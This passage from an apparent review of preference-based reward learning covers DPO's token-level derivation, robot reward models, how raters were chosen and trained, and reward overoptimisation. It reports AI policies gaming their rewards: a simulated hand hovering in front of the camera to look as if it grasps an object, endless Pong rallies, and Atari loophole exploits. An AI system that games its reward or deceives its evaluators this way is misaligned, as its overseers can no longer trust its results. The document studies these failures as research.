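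DPO's original derivation ignored these intermediate states and treated a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated the derivation token by token. For the best policy, they obtained

β log [ π\*(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ] = r + V\*(text after) − V\*(text before)

Here r is the reward for that token alone. If only the complete answer receives a score, r is zero for every token before the last. V\* is the expected remaining penalised reward under the best policy. The right-hand side is again an optimal advantage.

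Suppose a model can expect a score of 2.0 for its summary until it writes a wrong salary, which lowers the best score it can expect to 1.7. The wrong token's advantage is −0.3. With β = 0.2, the log of the ratio between the best policy's probability for that token and the reference model's is −1.5, so the best policy writes the token only 22% as often as the reference model does. The penalty applies to the wrong number even though the rater judged only the finished summary.

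Adding up the equation over a whole answer removes every V\* except the prompt's, because each of the others is added once and subtracted once. The prompt's V\*, which is β log Z under another name, is the same for both answers, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one answer's total from the other's. The DPO loss is the same as before, but a language model's raw outputs, which become probabilities, can now be read as a Q-function, an estimate of the total future reward after each possible next token.

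Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a model assigns credit this way, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and turned the entry-level job into a management position. The model's token scores were low at the two errors and changed little elsewhere. A few hand-picked examples cannot show how often this works, and the researchers called for larger studies.

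If the probabilities encode future reward, searching for a more probable answer should find a better one. A second, quantitative test checked this by keeping the five most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. This raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and quality fell, which the researchers took as a sign of overoptimisation.

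The derivation also helps explain why DPO often makes the preferred answers less likely. The logarithm in the formula, averaged over the reference model's answers, starts at zero and must become negative as the policy moves away from that model. Engineers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those are the answers whose probability falls.

Other researchers have built on the token-level reading. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses DPO to estimate each token's contribution to an answer's score, which it assumes is a linear combination of the tokens' scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a version of DPO that controls drift from the reference model at each token instead of over the whole answer.

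In a long conversation, a single reply is more like a clip than a complete run. A rater may prefer a reply that asks a useful question, even if it hasn't solved anything yet. Standard training maximises the score of each reply separately, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. This is hard to justify under partial return but correct under the regret model because, as Knox and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper, the rater's choice already accounts for what the reply makes possible later.

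### Robots: the current observation is not the whole state

A robot's camera shows only part of the situation. It doesn't show the spoon inside a closed drawer or how much sugar is already in the tea. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation relies on each action having a known result, as adding a token to a text does. They note that it does not generally apply to continuous movements. Robotics researchers have instead relaxed the Markov assumption by giving the reward model a memory.

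Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the 2017 formula in two ways:

appeal = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each reward rₜ now depends on everything in the clip up to step t. Each weight wₜ depends on the entire clip and indicates how much step t mattered to the rater. The weights reflect the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that remarkable moments strongly influence how people judge an experience. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns both the rewards and the weights from the comparisons.

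Suppose a robot carries a cup well for four steps, earning a reward of 1 at each, then drops it at the fifth and gets −3. The unweighted sum is +1. If the drop has a weight of 0.6 and the other steps have weights of 0.1 each, the weighted sum is −1.4.

The policy, however, trains on the unweighted rewards rₜ, each calculated from a window of recent steps. It therefore maximises a somewhat different quantity from the one used to model the raters' choices.

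Kim and colleagues compared three reward models, all trained on the same human comparisons. The Markov model's reward depended only on the current step, while the other two models could also use earlier steps. The table gives average scores over eight runs. For the handling tasks, the score is the success rate.

| Reward used for training | Ant in a maze | Walking and hopping | Handling objects |
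|---|---|---|---|
| True task reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Markov | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| History, older type of network | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The choice of network and the weights must have contributed to the gains, along with memory. The older network also had access to history, but it barely improved on the Markov model in the maze and did worse at handling objects. The improvement was smallest, at two points, on the tasks most like those of today's robot foundation models.

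Hejna and colleagues later used the walking and hopping comparisons to test contrastive preference learning on human judgements. Their results allow a rough comparison of the three approaches: keeping both of the 2017 assumptions, letting the reward depend on earlier steps, and replacing partial return with regret.

| Task and data | Both assumptions kept | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
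|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, partly expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, mixed data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, partly expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, mixed data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Average | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 |

Neither departure from the 2017 formula wins consistently. Hejna and colleagues think their method did badly on the second row because a single person had made those comparisons using rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret. The reward model in the first column, which kept both assumptions, averaged 80 here but only 62 in Kim and colleagues' experiments, which used the same human comparisons. The Preference Transformer's lead over it is 8 points here instead of 21, so much of the original lead probably came from how Kim's team had set up the baseline.

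### Robot reward models in 2026: memory or a clock?

Most current reward models for robots depend on more than the present moment. Robometer, RoboReward and the model by Torne and colleagues all use earlier frames of the run. Robo-Dopamine, a family of models that score the change between two moments, also receives the first frame for reference. The progress score of a system called Large Reward Models, however, uses a single frame.

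History supplies information that the current frame lacks, but it also reveals how much time has passed. In a successful demonstration, progress increases with time, so a model can do well in training by estimating progress from elapsed time alone. Progress stops increasing with time only when something goes wrong.

In their survey, Liang and colleagues tested for this with RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators reviewed each video frame by frame and marked every event that completed or undid part of the task. Software used these marks to calculate how much of the task was complete at each moment. The researchers gave the videos to 27 evaluators, including 19 specialised reward models and seven general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, and checked whether the evaluators' scores rose and fell at the right times.

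The most revealing attempts were the 131 in which the robot lost progress or never finished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the state of the task in most of these attempts. This was true of Robometer's score in 75% of the attempts and of GPT-6.1 Sol's in 39%. The difference was usually small, with a median gap between the two correlations of no more than 0.05 for every evaluator.

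A common test of reward models measures how well their scores agree with the order of frames in successful runs. A score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect 1.0, so the test cannot show whether a model recognises progress in the video. RoboReward scored 0.81, one of the best results among the specialised models, but it detected only 4% of the moments when the robot lost progress.

The benchmark contains 1,702 one-second steps in which the task state got worse. About half mark the end of a failed attempt, and another 41% follow a drop or a failed release. Only 66 follow the loss of something the robot had already achieved, for example when it shelves a book and then knocks over the shelf. The table shows how many of these 66 steps each of four specialised models detected. A model that often predicts a decline will catch some by chance, so the last column gives the share of all scored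 steps on which each model predicted one.

| Model | Lost achievements detected | Falls predicted overall |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8 billion parameters) | 68% | 33% |
| Robometer | 55% | 15% |
| VLAC-Cut | 15% | 9% |
| RoboReward | 0% | about 2% |

Robometer's result differs most clearly from chance, perhaps because its training included rewound videos. VLAC-Cut, a model that selects which parts of a recording to keep, was the best specialised model at detecting falls in general from a single camera, but it missed most of these. All 66 steps come from seven attempts, so the percentages could be quite different on another set of videos.

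When the robot knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, the true state of the task dropped to zero. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores for this attempt, and five of the scores fell to nearly zero. The scores from VLAC-Cut and another model, PRIMO-R1, ended higher than they were before the accident. Training on such scores would do little to teach a policy to keep the shelf standing.

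Some developers try to keep the learned reward from depending on elapsed time. ReWiND, an earlier model, marks only the first frame's position, so the network cannot count frames. RynnValue, which predicts the seconds left until completion, trains on frames sampled at random intervals and sometimes in shuffled order. The smaller version of RynnValue detected 51% of the falls in the benchmark, compared with Robometer's 26%. But only 15% of the falls it predicted were real, slightly below Robometer's 18%.

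## Who makes the comparisons

A learned reward can be no better than the choices it is learned from, whatever formula turns them into numbers. DeepMind (2017) presented the experiments on simulated robots and Atari games as first steps towards systems "that can be taught by non-expert users". Since then, trained freelancers, roboticists and language models have made the choices. Many experiments have instead used a program that looks up the right answer.

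### What the 2017 contractors knew

The contractors were unfamiliar with the simulated robots and the algorithm, but on the robot tasks their quick answers were at least half as useful as synthetic ones.

The contractors had more guidance than the one or two sentences per task that Christiano and colleagues mention in the main text. The full instructions ranked the criteria. For the one-legged hopper, contractors had to prefer the clip in which a particular joint moved to the right, and count moving left as worse than standing still. They could consider the joint's height only if the two clips were roughly tied. For the four-legged ant, standing upright came first, and speed was a tiebreaker.

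Rules like these are nearly reward functions in plain English. The researchers decided what mattered, and the contractors patiently looked for it. So the experiments show that laypeople can quickly apply an expert's description of a task, which is useful but easier than teaching a machine a goal of their own.

The backflip and the other two new behaviours came closest to that harder test, but the researchers rated those themselves, along with two of the standard robot tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the project, reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. The function worked, but the resulting backflip was much less elegant than the one they had taught with less than an hour of comparisons. Comparing clips can evidently save experts time too.

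### A hand in front of the camera

The same post describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on a screen. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only looked to the raters as if it was holding the object.

The method does not prevent a policy from learning to appear to grasp a ball instead of grasping it. On a flat image, a hand closed around a ball and a hand floating in front of it can look much the same. If raters approve of both, their ratings don't train the reward model to score the real grasp higher. Hovering is also much easier than grasping, so a policy that learns by trial and error will probably find it first. The policy could learn this without representing the rater or intending to mislead anyone.

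OpenAI kept the same raters and fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped them judge depth. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, and blame the single camera angle. A second camera might also have helped, but either remedy depends on somebody noticing that the grasp is fake, and the raters judging it had not.

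The evidence is an animation and a few sentences, with no figures for how often it happened. The example is still useful because the raters correctly judged what they saw, but what they saw left out the fact that mattered.

### Labellers who took a shortcut

In the first language experiments, the raters could see everything they needed, since the article and the summaries were all on the screen, but reading them took a long time. Raters in 2019 rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences, probably because copying is quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues had told them to penalise invented facts but had not told them to penalise copying.

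Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers themselves checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The policy trained only on comparisons accurately summarized 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The raters had therefore chosen something of value, though it wasn't what the researchers meant by a good summary.

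The quality checks could not easily have caught this preference for copied sentences. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, had a few trusted workers answer a large set of questions. It kept the questions on which several of them agreed, mixed these secretly into its freelancers' work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This finds people who click at random, but if the trusted workers also favour copied sentences, a freelancer who does the same will pass with a high mark.

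Checking workers' answers would have been even harder if they had given ratings instead of choices. An early version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a worker could pass the filter with a simple strategy, and good workers often used the scale differently from one another. Ratings also drifted as the policy changed and workers got used to its new output.

Ziegler and colleagues also warned against using the same raters to train and evaluate a model. If raters reward copying during training and then prefer the model that copies, their preference shows only that the training worked as designed.

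### Closer training

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues worked closely with their raters. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote the instructions. New raters went through paid training in which they learned, for some pairs, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers stayed on. The researchers kept in touch with them through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

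The copying shortcut was probably less attractive because raters were paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, and had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. The order mattered because a summary can seem clear to someone who has just read the post and baffle anyone else.

Both teams measured how often people agreed on summaries of Reddit posts. The raw figures are not comparable, because raters picked the best of four summaries in 2019 and the better of two in 2020, so guessing would give 25% agreement in 2019 and 50% in 2020. The last two columns show the figures rescaled so that guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%.

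| Who agrees with whom | 2019 | 2020 | 2019, above chance | 2020, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% | 48% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 77% | 17% | 54% |
| Two raters | 46% | 72% | 28% | 44% |

The researchers agreed with each other no better in 2020 than in 2019, so the task had not become easier. What changed was that the raters now agreed with the researchers as often as the researchers did among themselves. This is the best evidence that training raters works, though the two studies also used different models and different sets of summaries. (The 2019 paper contradicts itself on the researcher–rater figure. Its main text gives 46%, which would be 28% above chance, still far below the 2020 result.)

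Even so, people who had worked on the same task for months disagreed about a quarter of the time. But researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed with each other. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from haste or overlooked details rather than a real difference in taste.

One remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. With three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If each rater had departed from the researchers independently, it should have risen to about 81%:

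0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

The shortfall suggests that on some pairs most raters disagreed with the researchers in the same way, and asking more raters would not have changed the result. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair anyway, to cover more pairs. For random errors, a larger set of imperfect labels was better than a smaller, cleaner one. They found that dropping the raters with the poorest agreement did not improve the reward model, and that the model learned more when they kept the comparisons raters felt unsure about.

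### Choosing raters for a chatbot

OpenAI chose raters more deliberately for InstructGPT than it had for summarization. Summaries are judged by fairly narrow standards, but InstructGPT had to answer whatever customers typed, including questions on politics and other sensitive subjects. Applicants flagged offensive or upsetting text, ranked answers, and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with those of its own researchers, aiming for about 75% agreement. It hired about 40 contractors.

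These raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. A second group, which was not screened and produced no training data, agreed 77% of the time. So the screening did not make raters more consistent, though that was not its main purpose. High agreement is also generally a weak sign of quality, since raters who all use the same shortcut will often agree.

The developers used the second group to test whether the model had merely learned the tastes of 40 particular people. The newcomers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by similar margins, which suggests it had not. In another test, the developers divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. Most of what a reward model learns from one set of contractors therefore carries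 over to another set hired in the same way.

Preferences learned from these raters may carry over less well to other people. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The raters were also guessing what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted, because those customers did not rate the answers.

The preferences that laypeople record in a dataset like this partly reflect their employer's instructions. OpenAI had asked raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and it suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but reversed that order for the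 final tests.

### Specialists and AI raters

The contractors of 2017 could see at a glance whether a robot had fallen over, but few people can check a proof that quickly. InstructGPT's raters were generally told to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, so the dataset was least useful for the hardest subjects. Developers have since hired programmers, scientists and other specialists to rate answers in their own fields. These specialists cost far more than the minimum wage assumed in the 2017 cost estimate.

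A language model is much cheaper than a human rater and does not tire partway through a long document. It can also match ordinary raters on ordinary tasks. When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another. That supports using it to compare summaries. But if people agree only three times out of four, an AI rater can match that rate and still have consistent biases of its own, such as favoring long answers.

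AI raters in 2026 seem to do better when someone can spell out what a good answer is. In the work on learned rubrics described earlier, good written criteria helped a language model pick the answer people preferred when the prompt contained specific instructions, but made little difference on ordinary chat. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the result can often replace both human and AI raters. The case for human raters is therefore probably strongest in everyday conversation, where the standard is what people like, and in specialist work with no automatic check, where few people are qualified to judge.

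People still have an advantage in judging physical robots. In the RoboReward experiments, rewards from people produced better policies than grades from either of the AI models. The task was to grade runs rather than compare them, but the main difficulty in both is seeing what the gripper has done.

### Who judges a robot

The idea that everyday users should teach robots has lasted since 2017, and it makes more sense for robots than for chatbots, because a household robot has to learn things only its owner knows, such as where the cups go. DeepMind suggested in its announcement that people might one day give feedback in natural language. Torne and colleagues' raters came close to this when they named their own qualities to compare.

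Most feedback on robot foundation models has come from people who work with robots, or from software. Interventions require an operator who can steer the arm to correct its mistakes, and Robometer uses rules to make its comparisons.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the contractor with a vision-language model. The user describes the goal in a sentence, such as "fold the cloth". The software then shows the model two images from the robot's practice and asks which is closer to the goal. The answers train a reward model, much as human answers did in 2017. The researchers preferred comparisons to direct scores because the model's scores were noisy and inconsistent.

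The user now only has to write one sentence, but two old problems return. A still image, unlike a clip, does not show whether the cloth is being folded or unfolded. And a vision-language model that sees one image from one camera can be fooled by a hand floating in front of an object just as easily as the people who missed it.

### RoboArena: comparing policies across seven universities

The largest set of careful human comparisons between robot foundation models was collected to rank policies, not to train them. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) created *RoboArena* because they thought ordinary tests had become too narrow for robots that are supposed to do any task. A laboratory typically tries each policy on a few dozen fixed set-ups, which other laboratories can't reproduce exactly because their lighting, tables and cameras differ. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities use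 the same type of robot arm but invent their own tasks instead of reproducing fixed set-ups.

1. A central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator receives only the network addresses of the computers that run them.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and types an instruction.
3. The first policy attempts the task. The evaluator puts everything back as closely as possible, and the second policy tries.
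4. The evaluator gives each run a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy was better, and explains why in a few words.

The evaluator doesn't know which policies are running, and the policies' developers don't know who will test them or on what. This blinding matters because the evaluators were roboticists, some with a stake in the outcome. Karl Pertsch, one of the three core contributors, had also led the work behind π₀-FAST, the strongest policy in the test. The blinding is not perfect, since an experienced evaluator might recognise a policy by the way it moves.

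#### What a preference adds to a score

The evaluators compared seven policies in 612 paired trials. In 11% of the trials, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. For example, two comparisons would have been ties under a rule based on success. In one, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it on the way and had to pick it up again. In the other, both policies took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the one that set it down beside the bowl because that was more natural.

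A language model also turned the evaluators' typed remarks into a report on each policy, with links to the videos behind each statement. According to the report on the best policy, the robot handled cloth well, used tools poorly, and still moved when told to do "absolutely nothing". The model only summarised the judgments of the human evaluators.

#### From pairs to a ranking

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives each policy one score and ignores the task. Atreya and colleagues added the task's difficulty. In their model, A beats B when A would solve the task and B would not:

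P(A beats B) = σ(a − d) × [1 − σ(b − d)]

Here a and b are the abilities of policies A and B, d is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function. If a is 1 and b is 0, then on a task of difficulty 0, A succeeds and B fails 37% of the time, and the reverse happens 13% of the time. On a very easy task, with d = −4, these figures fall to 1.8% and 0.7%, because both policies nearly always succeed.

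The odds in A's favour are 2.7 to 1 in both cases, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Difficulty alone therefore changes how often a trial separates the policies, but not which of them it favours. The model also adjusts each policy's ability for each kind of task, so that it can describe a policy that is good with towels and bad with drawers. Nobody labels the kinds, so the software infers them from the preferences. With seven policies and the default of 60 kinds, the model fits 420 adjustments to 612 comparisons. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, but a model this flexible could easily fit noise.

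#### How well the ranking held up

To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The average progress scores from all these runs served as the true ranking. RoboArena's ranking correlated with it better than a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy did, and the model with task difficulty did better than plain Bradley–Terry. About 100 paired trials, or only about five per possible pair of policies, were enough for a good ranking.

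The design of the comparison favours RoboArena, though. The reference ranking used the same tasks as the paired trials and shared more than a quarter of its runs with them. The conventional test used different tasks, so it was bound to agree less with the reference. It is still fair to conclude that a narrow test poorly predicts how a policy will do on tasks chosen by seven groups of roboticists. The reference ranking was also based on progress scores, so a preference that captured something the scores had missed, such as the dropped mouse, could only count as an error.

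#### Compared with chatbot arenas

Atreya and colleagues modelled the project on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type any question, read two anonymous answers and vote for one. Both projects use blind pairs, let people choose the task, and build a ranking from votes. The main difference is that a vote takes more work with robots. Two chatbots can answer the same question at once, and the voter needs only a browser. A robot evaluator needs an arm and has to rebuild the scene between attempts. The evaluator may also have to stop a policy before it breaks something, so a trained person tries out each new policy before it joins.

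Chatbot Arena can draw on the general public, while RoboArena relies on specialists. To keep them running trials, RoboArena gives each laboratory one credit per trial, which the laboratory can spend on a trial of its own policy. Specialists are probably more attentive than casual visitors, but seven robotics groups may not ask robots to do the same things a family would.

People also try to game rankings that become popular. Atreya and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 4, which set off a dispute about cheating in chatbot rankings. They think robot policies are still too weak for gaming to be a serious danger, and they have not tested what happens if an evaluator votes dishonestly.

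### The rater who is never wrong

Much of the evidence on preference learning comes from synthetic comparisons, made by a program with access to the true reward. They are cheap and repeatable, and they were the only practical way for the 2017 team to average over several runs. But they rest on a strong assumption about raters, because the program makes no mistakes, uses information that no camera shows, and can distinguish two clips that differ only slightly.

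Language researchers have also used software in place of human raters. Ziegler and colleagues first used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which always picked the most positive continuation. The method needed 20,000 to 60,000 of its choices to do nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score. With people, 5,000 choices were enough for good results. Raters preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier in 77% of comparisons. The classifier could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, but that was a poor substitute for people's judgment of what made a story happy.

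In the robot and game experiments described earlier, human raters did better than the simulated rater on the ant and in Enduro, but clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge. The results from a perfect simulated rater are therefore neither an upper limit on what human feedback can achieve nor a safe estimate of it.

The three researchers behind PEBBLE and Anca Dragan tried to make simulated raters more realistic in *B-Pref* (2021). Their program starts from the true reward, and researchers can separately switch on different ways of departing from it.

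- It chooses at random, following the Bradley–Terry model, and researchers can set how strongly a gap in reward favours the better clip.
- It sometimes gives the wrong answer regardless of the gap, like a person who hits the wrong key.
- It skips pairs in which neither clip shows anything good.
- It calls a tie when the totals are close.
- It remembers the end of a clip better than the beginning. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the first step of a 50-step clip has less than 1% of the weight of the last.

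Wrong answers hurt performance the most. Methods that had performed well with a perfect rater, including PEBBLE, often did much worse once some of the labels were wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a method tested only on perfect labels.

All five departures still base the program's answers on the true reward, and none reproduces the two best-documented failures of human raters. The people who watched the robot hand and the labellers who looked for copied sentences were consistently wrong, each group in its own way, and a policy could learn to exploit those errors. To simulate them, the program would need a second reward for how good a behaviour looks, and researchers would have to guess in advance where it differs from the true reward.

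## When comparisons are collected, and how policies exploit learned rewards

A policy can exploit a reward model even if every comparison the model was trained on is correct. The reward model learns from a limited number of clips or answers, while training keeps changing the policy's behaviour. Eventually the policy behaves in ways that none of the examples showed, and the reward model's scores for that behaviour are guesses. The remedy used in 2017 was to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trained.

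### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The comparisons in this test were synthetic, so careless raters can't explain the failure. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

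1. An untrained policy misses most balls and hardly ever scores, so the early clips show many lost points and very few won ones.
2. From these clips, the reward model learns that letting the ball past is bad, but it learns little about winning a point.
3. The policy gets better at returning the ball and reaches long rallies, which the early clips did not contain.
4. No comparison has ever set a continuing rally against a winning shot, so the reward model may score the two about equally.
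5. The policy then gains nothing by trying to win the point, and it keeps the rally going.

Online feedback tends to correct the problem at step 4. Some of the improved policy's clips end in a won point, the rater prefers them, and the reward model changes accordingly.

Early comparisons still matter, because a policy needs a reasonable reward from the start. The researchers therefore asked for many comparisons at first, then reduced the rate roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. Such a schedule yields about as many comparisons between the first and second million steps as between the second and fourth million.

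### New policies, old reward models

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model from a complete training run trains a policy better than one that is still learning. For each of their nine Atari games, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the policy exploited loopholes in the reward model, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

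These reward models had learned from the full schedule of 6,800 comparisons, many made late in training, but those comparisons covered a different policy's play. The new policy presumably made different early moves and found loopholes that the first had never found, or that had since reopened. So the comparisons have to cover what the new policy does, even if they already include skilled behaviour.

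Loopholes also appeared in ordinary training. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. Once the exploit made up a noticeable share of the clips, raters could mark it as worse and close the loophole. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. Continued feedback can close a loophole only if raters can recognise the exploit. The people who approved of the robot hand hovering in front of an object would have kept approving of it, however many more clips they saw.

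### From continuous feedback to batches

In the first language experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept the 2017 arrangement of collecting comparisons throughout training. They retrained the reward model 19 times and paused training whenever the raters fell behind. By the time the policy had written half of the answers it would write during training, they had collected three quarters of the comparisons that followed the initial set.

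They also trained offline versions, whose reward model was trained only on the original language model's text. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the online version 71% of the time, and the researchers noticed that the offline version's summaries were often inaccurate. The same raters' preference for copied sentences had shaped the policy, so the 71% partly measures how well the online version had adapted to them. The timing made no difference on the two style tasks. With 5,000 comparisons each, raters chose the offline version 50% of the time for happiness and 48% for description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this is because the style tasks need so little data. A pretrained model can already distinguish happy text from sad, so training on the policy's new output adds less.

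Collecting feedback offline made training much simpler. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave up continuous collection to improve the quality of the labels. They sent raters a large batch of comparisons, retrained on everything collected so far, and then sent the next batch. They called this "the offline setting", but it lies between collecting all comparisons in advance and collecting them continuously. Each batch could include summaries from the current policy, as well as from the initial policy, the Reddit users and various baselines, so retraining periodically updated the reward model to reflect the current policy's output.

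Between batches, the policy trains on a frozen reward model, as it did in the Atari experiment that went wrong. The KL penalty reduces the risk by limiting how far the policy can drift.

### How far a policy can safely go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long a frozen reward model remains useful. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

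They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of about six answers gives d = 1 and a gold score of 0.75. Picking from about 150 gives d = 2 and the highest possible score, 1.0. Picking from 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gold score of 0.75 again, no better than picking from six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then checked it on up to 60,000.

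Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller policy's did. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, however.

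Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better among the training examples, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If noise accounts for half of the variation in its scores, an answer that scores two points above average will typically be one point better than average, so a higher score would still mean a better answer.

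In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the predicted score but left the gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty can keep a policy from moving too far from where it started, but it can't correct the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers.

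Fresh comparisons can, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much they help. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round starts again at the steep beginning of the curve, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d) + β × d × log k

With the same α and β as before and d = 10, one round gives 4.2 and four rounds give 7.7. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. Their gold standard was also a model, so the experiments don't cover cases where the raters are wrong.

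DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of DPO-type models as those models moved away from the reference model. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

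Collecting more comparisons raises the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The best gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A hundredfold increase, from 3,000 to 300,000, multiplies √(log M) by only about 1.26. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape.

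The paper explains this by comparing optimising a reward to picking the largest of many random numbers. The largest of a thousand draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million is only about 4.9 above. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the best answer that can be found from them is the best of those 2M. The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The theory covers pairs chosen without any knowledge of how good the answers are, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, of the kind used in 2017, to future work.

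### New answers, same judge

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that some papers from 2024 and 2025 suggested online preference training may often work better than offline training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains that fresh answers can expose mistakes in a model's ranking that a fixed set of comparisons hides. A standard dataset contains many answers the model is unlikely to write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared answers from one such dataset, UltraFeedback, with models' own answers. Depending on the model, its own answer was more probable in 84% to 97% of comparisons.

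*CroCo* (2026) found the opposite. The researchers trained a model with DPO both offline and online, using the same external reward model to score the answers. The offline version improved by about 0.6 within 200 steps and stayed there. The online version stayed within 0.2 of its starting point, and its results varied much more. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in online training. The policy keeps adjusting to the reward model's latest scores, so it learns to produce whatever features the reward model overvalues.

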